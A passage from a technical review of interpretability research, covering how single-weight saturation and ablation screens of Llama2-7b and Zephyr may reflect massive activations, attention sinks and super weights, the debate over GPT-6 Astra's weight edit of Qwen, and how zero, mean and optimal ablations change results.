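In the Gate matrix, the failure is larger when an output is pushed up than when it is pushed down, because SiLU turns a gate output of 3 into 2.86 but an output of −3 into only −0.14. Starting from an output near zero, a push upward opens the gate, and a larger push lets more of the corresponding output of Up through. A push downward can do little more than remove what that unit was already contributing. If a block's input sum is positive, the maximum edit opens its 64 gates and the minimum edit closes them, so the maximum should cause most of the phenotypes.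 If the sum is negative, the roles reverse and the minimum should cause most of them. Maximum and minimum phenotypes should therefore separate by input, and rows of the stored matrix should show much less of the complementary pattern.

Hu and colleagues also suspected SiLU, and they saw that the maximum and minimum phenotypes were clearly separated along the horizontal axis of their rearranged Gate pictures. But they transposed those pictures, which would normally make the horizontal axis the output axis. If so, the separation is along the wrong axis for the explanation given here. The separation would fit the explanation only if they sorted the matrix before transposing it, which a reader could check in their public code.

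Normalisation and softmax limit the size of an effect but often preserve its direction, so stripes and complementary patterns may remain even when the estimated size is badly wrong. Large changes can also produce a different kind of effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model toward four different tasks when added to its activations at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered toward one task and whose sum steered toward an unrelated third task. A square that produces a poem when set to the matrix maximum might therefore do something quite different at a tenth of that value, and neither result has to resemble the square's normal contribution.

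### Running the screen on shuffled weights

If the patterns come from the algebra, they should also appear in a network that has learned nothing. Shuffling the weights within each matrix is an easy way to make one, because it keeps every maximum and minimum but destroys the arrangement that training produced. A shuffled model writes nonsense, so the comparison should use the change in m between two fixed tokens on a fixed input instead of changes in the text. If complementary patterns appeared in the shuffled model, they would not be evidence of learned functions. If the stripes were missing, the result would be harder to interpret, because training might make some inputs unusually large.

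A more targeted test would be to shuffle the weights in just one matrix and screen it again. Its inputs for the same text would not change, because they come from earlier parts of the model. The derivation predicts that the column stripes would therefore stay where they were, whereas a map of what individual weights do should change completely. The test would work best on matrices that the model can lose without much damage, since a badly damaged model would also have different output sensitivities.

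Hu and colleagues report neither control. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) provides a precedent. In that study, the language model Claude Opus 5.5 tried to infer from the weights of small networks what they had been trained to do. Kundu included 10 untrained networks, all of which Claude identified as untrained, and versions of the trained networks with their hidden units reordered. Without the untrained networks, it would have been hard to tell a confident answer about a trained network from a guess.

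### Writer edits as pushes along a fixed direction

An extreme edit in a Down matrix adds c·S_J·1_I directly to the residual stream. The row determines the direction of the push, while the column and the choice of extreme determine its strength and sign. Edits in the same row of the Down matrices in layers 1 and 30 therefore push in the same direction.

This would explain why edits that made Zephyr open its texts with the same rare word were in the same rows. At the end of the model, each token's score is the dot product of the normalised stream and that token's vector. A push along 1_I changes the score in proportion to the sum of the vector's 64 entries at the coordinates in I, after the final gain. If the push is strong enough, the token with the largest sum gets the highest score. A push in the opposite direction favours the token with the most negative sum. Each row should therefore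 have a few characteristic words.

The positions fit this account well. Edits with the same opening word were mostly in different columns, as if scattered at random, while edits with different opening words often shared a column. We would expect both findings if rows select the word and columns supply the strength. Hu and colleagues call the shared rows an intriguing question. One could investigate it using the published weights, without running the model, by adding up the 64 entries for every token in the "staring" row and checking whether "staring" comes near the top or bottom of the list. Layer 30 is the best place to try, because only one layer follows it.

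The account has to explain why Zephyr wrote "staring" once and then continued with a poem, although the edit was active at every token. The push may have been strongest at the end of the prompt, or more words may have been plausible at the first position than at later ones. Recording S_J at each position would distinguish these explanations. Later layers may also respond differently to the same push depending on where it enters, so edits in the same row may produce different words.

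### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen

In November 2026 researchers argued over a weight edit that has the same algebraic form. Qwen3.5-0.8B can write out its reasoning before it answers, but it often repeats the same few lines until it reaches its token limit. Even with a limit of 32,768 tokens, this happened on 93% of the problems in MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the model better at mathematics without computing gradients. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and the score rose from 7.9% to 48.1%. The score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, tripled. Takehi and colleagues called this "natively editing" the weights and predicted that language models would soon optimise networks by reasoning about their weights.

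Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, reconstructed the edit from the logs that Takehi and colleagues released. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive and a looping version of the same reasoning, and ran Qwen on them. The difference between the average residual streams gave a direction u, scaled to length 1. Astra then changed columns w_j of the Down matrices in layers 15 and 19:

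w_j → w_j − α·(u·w_j)·u

Together, the changes to one matrix form the rank-one matrix u·vᵀ, where v_j = −α·(u·w_j). The screen's edit has 1_I in place of u and c·1_J in place of v. If h is the vector of inputs to Down, Astra's edit adds (v·h)·u to the residual stream, so the added vector has a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the input.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, pointed out that this is equivalent to context-dependent activation steering, which adds a chosen vector to a model's activations as it runs, in an amount that varies with the input. In Syed's measurements, the 64 edited columns in each layer wrote 40% to 56% more along u on looping texts than on finished ones, so the steering was stronger when the model was looping.

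Setting α to 1 removes the columns' output along u, which amounts to zero ablation of one direction, while a larger α adds output in the opposite direction. According to Barry's account of the logs, the unedited model's accuracy on practice problems was about 9%, and it rose to 33% after this removal in every column of the two layers. At α = 3 accuracy was 48%. The final edit used α = 6 on 64 columns per layer, so that a column which had written +a along u now wrote −5a, and accuracy reached 55%. A random direction gave 12.5%. The gain at α = 1 is evidence that the two layers' output along u was helping to keep the loops going. The further gain shows that pushing the other way also helps, but it is weaker evidence about what those columns normally do. The mutagenesis screen has no comparable evidence from removal, because setting weights to zero did almost nothing.

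Syed tested the case where the inputs are nearly constant. Fine-tuning the 1,398 weights with the largest gradients raised Qwen's score on MATH-500 from about 15% to 43%, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Of these weights, 888 multiplied just four inputs, including the steadiest one in each of the first three layers. Syed trained only the four corresponding columns, then multiplied each column's change by the average value of its input to get one fixed vector per layer. Adding the three vectors to the unedited model gave 45.8% on 96 problems, compared with 42.7% for the model with edited weights and 11.5% for the original. However, the model with the vectors finished its reasoning on 57 problems, compared with 69 for the edited one. Moving all three vectors to layer 0 gave only 20.8%, so it matters where they are added. These trained changes were small, with vectors of length 0.23 to 0.28, so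 they confirm the algebra under gentler conditions than setting a weight to its matrix's maximum.

Wang and colleagues concluded that Astra had behaved like a clever researcher applying a known technique. Honnibal (2026) objected in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that Astra read raw weights only in networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For Qwen, it wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of problems. Goedecke (2026) thought a skilled human could have done all the tasks, in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*. Barry replaced Astra's eight-hour search for v with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. Using Astra's direction, the resulting edit scored 51.7% on MATH-500 with 16,291 changed weights, while Astra's own edit scored 50.9% with 130,188. Using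 a direction that Barry found with a simple repetition detector, the linear program's edit scored 47.8%.

The edit is still a weight edit, because the two descriptions refer to the same arithmetic. Astra also found the direction and the layers itself. Its prompt mentioned looping as a possible problem but not how to fix it, and Wang and colleagues found that its short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's own answers. In *Weight-Space Programming*, Maier (2026) praised the release of the complete logs, which Barry's reanalysis relied on. The critics have the stronger case on what the result means for interpretation. A successful edit to a weight matrix shows that pushing along some direction works, and one can find that direction from activations without understanding the individual weights.

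The edit also didn't add much mathematical ability. Unedited Qwen scored 41.0% in Syed's test with its reasoning mode off, and Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent run that gave 44% to 52%. On Gemma 3 270M, a model that rarely loops, Astra's edits raised the score from 6.8% to 7.7% at most. According to Barry, Takehi and colleagues wrote that editing could remove an obstacle hiding an ability but could not add one the model lacked.

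Some weight edits can't be described as a push along one direction. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes fine-tuning a model once toward a behaviour and once toward its opposite, then adding the difference between the two sets of weight changes to the model. This often generalised further than activation steering. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes edits that act as memory units gated by context. The steering account fits a square in a Down matrix because the edit is nearly rank one and its output goes straight into the residual stream. The effect of an edit to Gate or Q passes through a nonlinear step first.

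Edits in several other parts of Qwen also stopped the loops. Syed's edits were in layers 0 to 2 and pushed in directions almost at right angles to Astra's. In Kundu's replication, Claude Opus 5.5 changed the scale of the final normalisation and the scores of "Wait" and the end-of-reasoning marker, and reached 51.4% to 58.1%. In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) had Astra search three more times, and each time it edited the Down matrix of layer 23. Changing 1,023 weights in one column gained 29.45 percentage points, a rank-one edit of 1,037,572 weights gained 5.00, and an edit of 1,981,083 weights gained 27.30. Syed got 43.4% by training 139,750 weights at random positions, but only 16.3% with 1,398. Because edits in so many places can stop the loops, the success of any one edit does not show that the looping originates where the edit was made.

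## Massive activations and the weights the screens flag most

The algebra predicts a stripe in a phenotype map wherever one input to a matrix is far larger than the others. The massive activations in Llama2-7b are such inputs and may explain the columns that stood out most in Hu and colleagues' screen. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports massive activations in a wide range of models.

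### Setting four numbers to zero or to their average

Sun, Chen and colleagues count an activation as massive if its size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median in the same layer. When Llama2-7b processes a short text, its residual stream holds about 40,000 numbers at each layer, and at most four are massive. In one example, their sizes were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. Massive activations in this model are always at coordinates 1415 and 2533, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break. They appear abruptly in the output of layer 1 (counting from 0, as Hu and colleagues do) and stay almost constant until layer 30. Their sizes also vary little between texts. Over 100 texts, the largest averaged 2,557, with a standard deviation of 141.

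Sun, Chen and colleagues tested whether the model needs these numbers by changing all four where they first appear and letting the computation continue. They measured perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of 5 corresponds to choosing among five equally likely tokens. Setting the four numbers to zero raised perplexity from 5.47 to infinity and cut average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 69% to 37%. Zeroing the same number of ordinary activations did no harm. Setting the four numbers to their averages left perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 69%.

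Replacing the four numbers with zero or with their averages removes any information they carried about the text. The averages did no damage, so that information hardly mattered. The collapse came entirely from the value zero, which later layers never normally receive at those places. Li and Janson would call this spoofing. The model depends on a large constant being present, but a researcher who tried only zero could easily have concluded that the four numbers carried vital information.

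Not all other models depend on the constant. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) repeated both replacements on more than a dozen models. The table gives some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text.

| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5.13 | 8,977 | 5.13 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million | 4.99 |
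| Gemma-7B | 6.40 | 2.76 × 10²⁴ | 6.40 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 109.65 | 10.89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Falcon-2-11B | 4.91 | 5.28 | 4.91 |
| Phi-4-14B | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Setting massive activations to their averages was harmless in every row, while setting them to zero caused anything from no damage to total damage. Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict how much damage zeroing would cause. Models whose massive activations rise suddenly in the first layers and fall suddenly in the last ones tended to depend on them more, but Gemma-7B was an exception. They found no massive activations in OLMo-2-1124-7B. Llama2-7b and Mistral 7B, the base of Zephyr, both collapse when these activations are set to zero, so the two screened models are among those where these coordinates matter most.

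### How the first token becomes an attention sink

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced the massive activations of Llama2-7b to the feed-forward block of layer 1. On the affected tokens, the SiLU function in that block leaves its input almost unchanged, so output coordinate k is approximately

output_k ≈ Σ_i Down_ki · (Gate_i·x) · (Up_i·x)

where Gate_i and Up_i are row i of those matrices. The input x appears twice in each term, so the output grows with its square. At the massive coordinates, Down has an exceptionally large weight for some i, and rows i of Gate and Up point in nearly the same direction. The sum then reduces to about λ(s·x)², where s is a single direction and λ a large number. If a token's vector points along s, the block turns it into a spike. All the massive coordinates share nearly the same s, which is why they spike together and in fixed proportions.

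The first token points along s because it can attend only to itself. The early attention blocks therefore apply the same fixed linear map to it in every text, and this map turns it toward s. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary at the start of a text, 31,887 developed massive activations. Full stops and line breaks attend mostly to themselves in the early layers, so they also end up pointing along s.

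Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that massive activations similarly begin at a single layer in several model families. In Qwen3-4B, this is layer 7. The normalisation before that layer's feed-forward block magnifies the first token much more than the others, and the block then magnifies it further. They think the block is the main cause and the normalisation controls the scale.

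After the spike has formed, normalisation removes almost everything else about the token. The ratio between a token's two massive activations is nearly fixed, so the four sizes in the example above pair up as 2,622 with 1,547 and 802 with 477. With 4,096 coordinates, RMSNorm turns both pairs into roughly 55 and 33, which removes the threefold difference between the two tokens. An ordinary activation of 0.2 beside the larger pair shrinks to about 0.004. Later blocks therefore receive nearly the same vector from both tokens in every text, with two large entries and the rest close to zero.

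From layer 2 onward, most attention in Llama2-7b goes to these tokens, which are called attention sinks because they attract a large share of attention whatever their meaning. In *Massive Spikes in LLMs are Bias Vectors*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how the attention matrices treat the near-constant vector. The queries of ordinary tokens had a cosine similarity of about 0.50 with the sink's key, compared with about −0.20 with the keys of other ordinary tokens. The V matrix mapped the vector almost to zero, so a head that attends to the sink can add very little to the residual stream even though its attention shares must add up to one. Sun, Chen and colleagues had described the sink's contribution as a constant bias added to the attention output. The two accounts differ on how much the sink adds, but in both the amount hardly depends on the text.

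Chen and colleagues also removed the spikes by setting the spiking tokens to zero before the spikes could form. They then inserted stored average keys and values for those tokens in the later layers and put a stored vector back into the residual stream near the end of the network. With these replacements, Llama2-7b's perplexity rose only from 5.47 to 5.48. Removing the spikes without them ruins the model's performance, so this is good evidence that the spikes affect other tokens through the sink's keys and values.

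A language model can do without either spikes or attention sinks if its designers change the architecture. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained a series of 7-billion-parameter models from scratch. The standard design had a perplexity of 10.1, spikes of up to 3,818 and a score of 46% on a measure of how common sinks are. Adding a normalisation after each block cut the largest spike to 520 but left the sink score at 45%, with a perplexity of 9.8. Adding gates to the attention output that depended on the current input cut the largest spike to 202 and the sink score to 4.5%, with a perplexity of 10.0. They infer that sinks substitute for a missing gate and help some heads concentrate on nearby words, while spikes are a by-product of where the normalisation is placed. Shi and colleagues report that weakening the sinks a little, without removing them, slightly improved a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on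 several tests.

### Matching the coordinates to the columns

Hu and colleagues numbered their squares by dividing each coordinate by 64. Doing the same with the massive activations gives the match below. They do not mention massive activations, so the comparison is an inference made in this reference.

| Model | Coordinate of massive activation | Divided by 64 | Sensitive column in the V matrices |
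|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7b | 1415 | 22.1 | 22 |
| Llama2-7b | 2533 | 39.6 | 39 |
| Mistral 7B, base of Zephyr | 2070 | 32.3 | 32 |

Coincidence is a poor explanation for these matches. Each V matrix has 64 columns of squares, so the chance of picking columns 22 and 39 at random is 1 in 2,016, and the chance that a third random pick, for Zephyr, would be column 32 is 1 in 64.

The value for Zephyr needs more support, because Sun, Chen and colleagues discuss coordinate 2070 mainly for Mixtral, a larger model from the same company. But their appendix reports the same coordinate for Mistral 7B, and Chen and colleagues show a dominant spike near coordinate 2100 in a later version of Mistral 7B. Massive activations also stayed in place when Mistral 7B was fine-tuned to follow instructions, so they probably did in Zephyr too. None of these researchers measured Zephyr itself, though doing so would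 only require running one sentence through the model once.

The match also requires the columns to be inputs to V, because the massive activations are in the stream that V multiplies. The columns are inputs, because a position numbered 32 can exist only on the input side. Zephyr's V matrix has 4,096 inputs, which make 64 squares along that side, but only 1,024 outputs, which make 16 along the other.

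The screen's main text gives the sensitive column in layer 1 of Llama2-7b as 22, but one figure legend gives it as 23. Column 23 would cover coordinates 1472 to 1535, which don't include 1415. The columns in the legend may be numbered from one. The public code and data should show which number is right.

### What a saturated V block adds to the sink

Saturating a block adds c·S_J to each of its 64 outputs, where c is the extreme value and S_J is the sum of the block's inputs. On a sink token, S_J is about 55 in column 39 and about −33 in column 22, before the learned gain. In most other columns it is close to zero, because normalisation shrinks the ordinary activations there. On an ordinary token, S_J is typically about 8 in magnitude, and its sign varies from token to token.

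Suppose c is 1.5 and a head gives 80% of its attention to the sink. Saturating a block in column 39 then adds 1.5 × 55 × 0.8 = 66 to each of the 64 outputs in that head's blended value. Saturating a block in an ordinary column would add at most about 1.5 × 8 × 0.2 = 2.4 through the remaining 20% of attention, or less where contributions from different tokens cancel. The edit to column 39 therefore writes one large constant vector into the sink, and the O matrix carries a share of it into the residual stream at every later token whose heads attend to the sink.

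The learned gain could change these figures a lot. Training may have made it small at coordinates 1415 and 2533, which would reduce the pushes in proportion. Anyone with the published weights can look up the gains.

This account would explain why the sensitive squares in the maps form a column and respond to both extremes, as they would with any very large input. It would also explain why the columns stay in the same place across layers and texts, since the spikes keep the same coordinates. Hu and colleagues found that, in most V matrices, the edits with the lowest law scores were in column 39 of Llama2-7b and column 32 of Zephyr. Edits in these columns also badly disrupted the fruit-fly text, which fits the account because a constant that reaches all later tokens should harm both tasks.

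The account also suggests why the V matrices stood out, although Q, K, Gate and Up receive normalised spikes too. Chen and colleagues point out that a sink's query affects only the sink's own output, and that its feed-forward output stays at its position. Other tokens use only the sink's key and value. Changing the key can shift a head's attention toward or away from the sink, but the attention shares still add up to one, while the value has no comparable limit.

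If this is right, the phenotype is almost the opposite of the weights' normal contribution. V normally maps the sink's vector to nearly zero, so the weights in these columns must either be small or cancel each other. Saturation replaces that near-zero contribution with a huge one. When a map marks these squares as the most important in the matrix, it therefore reflects the size of their input. The weights do serve a function in one sense, because the sink's value has to stay small, but many arrangements of small weights would keep it small equally well.

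This explanation fits the early layers less well, because the columns also appear in the V matrices of layers 0 and 1, where the massive activations have not yet formed. An edit there could still weaken or misplace the spike by changing the fixed map that turns the first token toward s. That would explain why early V edits are harmful, but not why editing columns 22 and 39 does more harm than editing others, unless coordinates 1415 and 2533 already carry larger inputs than their neighbours. Recording the inputs to V in the first two layers would show whether they do.

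Three experiments would test the account in the later layers. In Llama2-7b, the spikes are gone before layer 31, so the two columns should stand out less in that layer's V matrix. A screen of OLMo-2-1124-7B should find no such columns. The most direct test would be to repeat the edits in column 39 while holding the sink's values at the stored averages of Chen and colleagues. If the phenotypes disappeared, they must have been transmitted through the sink.

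### Super weights

The evidence so far concerns activations and blocks of weights, but Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found single weights whose removal ruins a model, which they call super weights. These are always in a Down matrix, usually in an early layer, and they help produce the massive activations. In Llama2-7b, the super weight is in layer 1, in the row for coordinate 2533 and the column for intermediate number 7890. In Mistral 7B, it is in layer 1, row 2070, column 7310, and the row independently confirms the coordinate used for Zephyr. These weights fit the formula for the spike, where a large Down_ki multiplies the product of Gate and Up.

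Yu and colleagues locate a super weight by running a single prompt and looking for a layer where Down has both an extreme input and an extreme output. The position of the extreme input gives the weight's column, and the position of the extreme output gives its row. They set the weight to zero and repeat the search until the extreme activations are mostly gone. Most models they examined had one to three super weights, and none had more than six.

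Their main tests used the original Llama-7B, an older model than the one in the screen.

| Edit to Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.11% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.14% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other largest weights set to zero | 69.22% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.09% | 721 |

Removing one weight did far more damage than removing 7,000 others, some of them larger. It also cut the massive activation by 75% and shifted the model's predictions toward common words and punctuation. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%, while the damaged model's most probable next word was "the", at 9%.

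The last row of the table shows a rescue test, in which the researchers removed the weight but restored the massive activation. They calculate that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, but that figure may be too high. On two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and Winogrande, the rescued model's scores match the intact model's to the second decimal, which is odd for a model with a perplexity of 721 and may be a copying error. On the other five tests, the rescue recovered about 31%. Much of the damage remained either way, possibly because the weight also makes smaller contributions at ordinary tokens.

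Yu and colleagues also multiplied the super weight by factors from 0 to 3. Some amplification improved accuracy very slightly. The effect may have been so small because of normalisation. When a spike already accounts for most of a vector's length, enlarging it barely changes the normalised result.

The dose test implies that a screen that saturated weights one at a time could flag thousands of weights with no important role and miss the indispensable super weight. Setting the super weight to the extreme with the same sign would leave it the same or make it larger, which might have little effect. But every other weight in its column multiplies the same large input. If the super weight turns that input into a spike of about 2,000, setting another weight in the column to the same extreme would create a spike at least as large at the wrong coordinate. Only setting the super weight to zero or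 the opposite extreme would be sure to reveal its importance.

### The replication and the attempt to train super weights

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal test by zeroing the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models. All five models collapsed. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13.09 to 47,951 and lowered accuracy on a test of school science questions from 60.6% to 27.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. In Mistral 7B, removing one weight made perplexity infinite. OLMo-7B still scored 60.5% on the science test even though its perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, so multiple-choice tests can miss severe damage.

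In five further models, Subramanian and colleagues instead zeroed the two largest weights in the Down matrices. This had no measurable effect, even in Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose largest weights were bigger than those of OLMo-1B (1.20 compared with 0.83). The result supports the claim that size alone doesn't identify super weights. It doesn't support their broader conclusion that removing super weights does not degrade all language models, because they did not search these five models for activation spikes. Owen and colleagues also studied two of the five, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, and found that zeroing the massive activations raised perplexity from 9.07 to 6,249 in the first and from 7.26 to 18,441 in the second. Some weights in these models must produce those activations, and several may do so together, but neither team looked for them.

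In the replication, Subramanian and colleagues also tested whether important weights are good ones to train. They trained between 100 and 8,192 of these weights on the science questions and froze the rest of OLMo-1B. Accuracy fell from 61% to about 25%, and training the neighbours of those weights as well did not help. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the Down matrices, excluding the super weights, raised accuracy to 64%. LoRA, a standard method that adds a small low-rank change to whole matrices, reached 67%.

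The paper calls all the weights trained in the failed runs super weights, but Yu and colleagues listed only two in OLMo-1B, so most of the 8,192 can't be weights that ruin the model on their own. The methods section describes choosing the trained weights by size, while the limitations section says they came from activation spikes. The random comparison also used only one seed. The experiment does show that training only the weights this procedure selected is a bad way to teach the model a task. If those weights had held knowledge specific to the science questions, training them should have been an efficient way to improve the answers.

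### Critical neurons and damage to every task

Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, found a similar dependence by silencing neurons, their term for single activations inside a model's blocks. Silencing a neuron is a larger edit than changing one weight, because an output of Down combines thousands of weights. They added noise to each model's input and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. Then, starting with the top-ranked neuron, they set one more neuron at a time to zero until perplexity had risen at least tenfold.

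The tests covered 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Silencing as few as three neurons wrecked a 72-billion-parameter model with more than 1.1 billion neurons. The critical neurons were mostly outputs of Down matrices in the first and last layers, and the method picked the same ones for every input text longer than ten tokens. The damage came suddenly. A 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, for example, collapsed only when the third neuron was silenced. Three large models lost their abilities on all seven tests they were given, which included mathematics, programming and factual questions.

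Qin and colleagues compare these neurons to small groups of brain cells on which particular mental functions depend. But they only replaced the neurons' values with zero, which gives misleading results at massive activations. In Gemma-7B, zeroing three neurons raised perplexity from 9.98 to 6 × 10²¹. Owen and colleagues saw a similar jump in the same model when they zeroed the massive activations, but no change when they replaced them with their averages. If the critical neurons are the ones that produce massive activations, as their positions suggest, then replacing each with its average at the affected tokens should also be harmless.

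Super weights, massive activations and probably critical neurons provide general support to the network, and there is no sign that they perform a particular task. Removing them harms every task, and the constant they supply is nearly the same for every text. A faithful causal map could still list a real function for the super weight of Llama2-7b, such as "helps produce the spike at coordinate 2533 on the first token". Removal and, in part, rescue support that entry, but it would not link the weight to a subject or skill such as law, fruit flies or grammar. The architecture experiments narrow the claim further, since models trained with a different normalisation or with gates predict text equally well without large spikes.

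### The same layers and Zephyr's opening words

The super weights can be used to check the zero edits, the part of the screen that Hu and colleagues set aside. These edits covered every square, including the one that contains each model's super weight. That square is at row 39, column 123 of the Down matrix in layer 1 of Llama2-7b, and it should be at row 32, column 114 of the same matrix in Zephyr. Zeroing either square should destroy the model's output. If the data show no effect there, either the zero edits or the coordinates are wrong. If the output does collapse, the nearly blank zero map correctly marked the most important weight in each model.

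Massive activations may also help explain why the edits that made Zephyr begin its texts with a rare word were especially common in the Down matrices of layers 1 and 30. In Llama2-7b, layer 1 creates the spikes and layer 30 cancels them by adding large values of the opposite sign. Zephyr's super weight is also in layer 1. If Zephyr's spikes end in layer 30 too, Down receives its most extreme inputs in these two layers.

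This could explain why "staring" appeared once, at the start, although the edit was active throughout. In Mistral 7B, massive activations occur on the first token, on punctuation and on a few words such as "of". The fruit-fly prompt ends in a colon, and the 151 test prompts were mostly short sentences, which usually end in a punctuation mark. If the last token of a prompt carries a spike, Down in layer 30 receives a huge input at the position where the model chooses its first word. A saturated block in the right column would then push that choice strongly in a fixed direction. The next position holds an ordinary word, so the input would be small again and the model could continue normally.

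This explanation is a conjecture, and removing the final punctuation mark from each prompt would test it. If the spike is responsible, "staring" should become much less common as an opening word, even with the same weight edits.

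## Zero, mean, resampled, optimal and noisy replacements compared

Setting the massive activations of Llama2-7b to zero ruined the model, while setting them to their averages did no harm. The choice of replacement also changes the results for more ordinary parts of a network, and several teams have measured how much by removing the same parts in more than one way. Most of them replaced activations or whole components, and the aphasia studies edited millions of weights at a time, so none of this is direct evidence about single weights.

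### How much damage optimal ablation avoids

Li and Janson measure the damage from a replacement as

Δ = E[ L(M_a(X), M(X)) ]

where M(X) is the intact model's prediction on input X, M_a(X) is its prediction when the ablated part has the value a, and L is the loss between the two. Their proposition that the best constant does the least damage, Δ_opt ≤ Δ, holds for every replacement that does not depend on the input. It doesn't say how large the difference is, so they measured it.

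The experiments used GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, and sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the next word should be "John". Each attention head and feed-forward block was ablated in several ways. One of these, counterfactual ablation, replaces the part's value with its value on a matched sentence with different names.

| Replacement | Damage from optimal ablation as a share of the damage from this one (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
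|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |
| Counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |

For the median component, spoofing therefore accounted for about 89% of the damage from zeroing, compared with 82% for resampling and 67% for the mean. Resampling did worse than the mean even though it used only values that the component really takes. A value from another sentence carries information about the wrong names, which can distort what later layers compute. The last column, which matters more for maps, shows that zeroing ranked components differently as well as exaggerating their importance.

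Noise can also obscure which layers matter. Li and Janson repeated causal tracing, which hides the subject of a sentence such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of" and then restores one part of the model at a time to measure how much of the right answer's probability returns. The standard version adds random noise to the subject's vectors, but they used a fitted constant instead. In GPT-2-XL, the average probability of the right answer fell from 30.6% to 12.3% with noise and to 8.7% with the constant. The constant did more damage even though they had fitted it to do as little as possible, so the noise must have left some information about the subject in place. Restoring five attention layers around layer 32 recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, while no group of five recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Groups centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered an average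 of 1.7% with the constant and 7.0% with noise. The noisy version probably overstated the contribution of many layers by a small amount.

Optimal ablation, however, makes a part that only supplies a constant look unimportant, because the fitted constant preserves that contribution. The massive activations are an example. Zero ablation detects such parts, while optimal ablation detects parts that pass on information about the particular input. A map of what weights do would need both results, kept separate.

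Optimal ablation has had mixed results for finding circuits, the small subnetworks that researchers think perform particular tasks. Li and Janson found circuits of 1,000 connections in GPT-2 Small and replaced the rest of the model with fitted constants. This did 62% less damage than the best circuits did with means, and 88% less than with resampled values. The results were less encouraging in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025). It scores circuits by their distance from the full model's behaviour, where 0 is perfect and random circuits score about 0.75. On the task with the names, GPT-2 Small's circuits scored 0.30 with optimal constants, 0.29 with means and 0.03 with counterfactual values. On multiple-choice questions, the scores for a small Qwen model were 0.11, 0.21 and 0.07.

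The test was slightly unfair to optimal ablation, because Mueller and colleagues evaluated all the circuits with counterfactual values, which favoured circuits found the same way. To save computing time, they also fitted the constants in advance, although Li and Janson recommend fitting them together with the circuit. They left the method out for larger models because it took too long. The proposition still holds, so optimal ablation remains the best way to measure what a given part passes on, but it may be too slow for screening millions of parts.

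### Circuits under different replacements

Zeroing components makes circuits look larger. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) ablated the components of GPT-2 Small one at a time, from the last layer to the first. They permanently deleted any component whose ablation changed the predictions by less than a set threshold. At the same threshold, zero ablation left a larger model than mean ablation did.

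One of García-Carrasco and colleagues' tasks was to predict the last letter of an acronym, as in "The Chief Executive Officer (CEO". When they replaced components with zeros, they could remove only about 20% of the model before accuracy collapsed, and the results varied from run to run. When they used means instead, they removed 33% and kept 100% accuracy, with only two attention heads left alongside the feed-forward blocks. They think zeroing more often sends later components outside their usual range, so more components appear necessary. Depending on the task and settings, their pruned models kept only 20% to 57% of the heads that earlier researchers had identified by hand. Averages could replace the others without much loss.

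The choice of replacement can also determine whether an effect appears. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes circuits that seemed to work slightly better on the band of inputs they came from than on other bands. This advantage was statistically significant in every model with resampling but in none with means. With zeros it disappeared, and in two models it reversed. The paper concludes that the advantage came from the resampled activations, not from specialisation. The comparison with means is weaker evidence for the larger models, because the part shared by all the circuits had almost no accuracy there to begin with.

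The outcome can also depend on the model. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) reports circuits that worked when the rest of the model was given values from an altered prompt. When the rest was given mean values instead, circuits for the same task scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B but 0.92 in Llama-3.2-1B.

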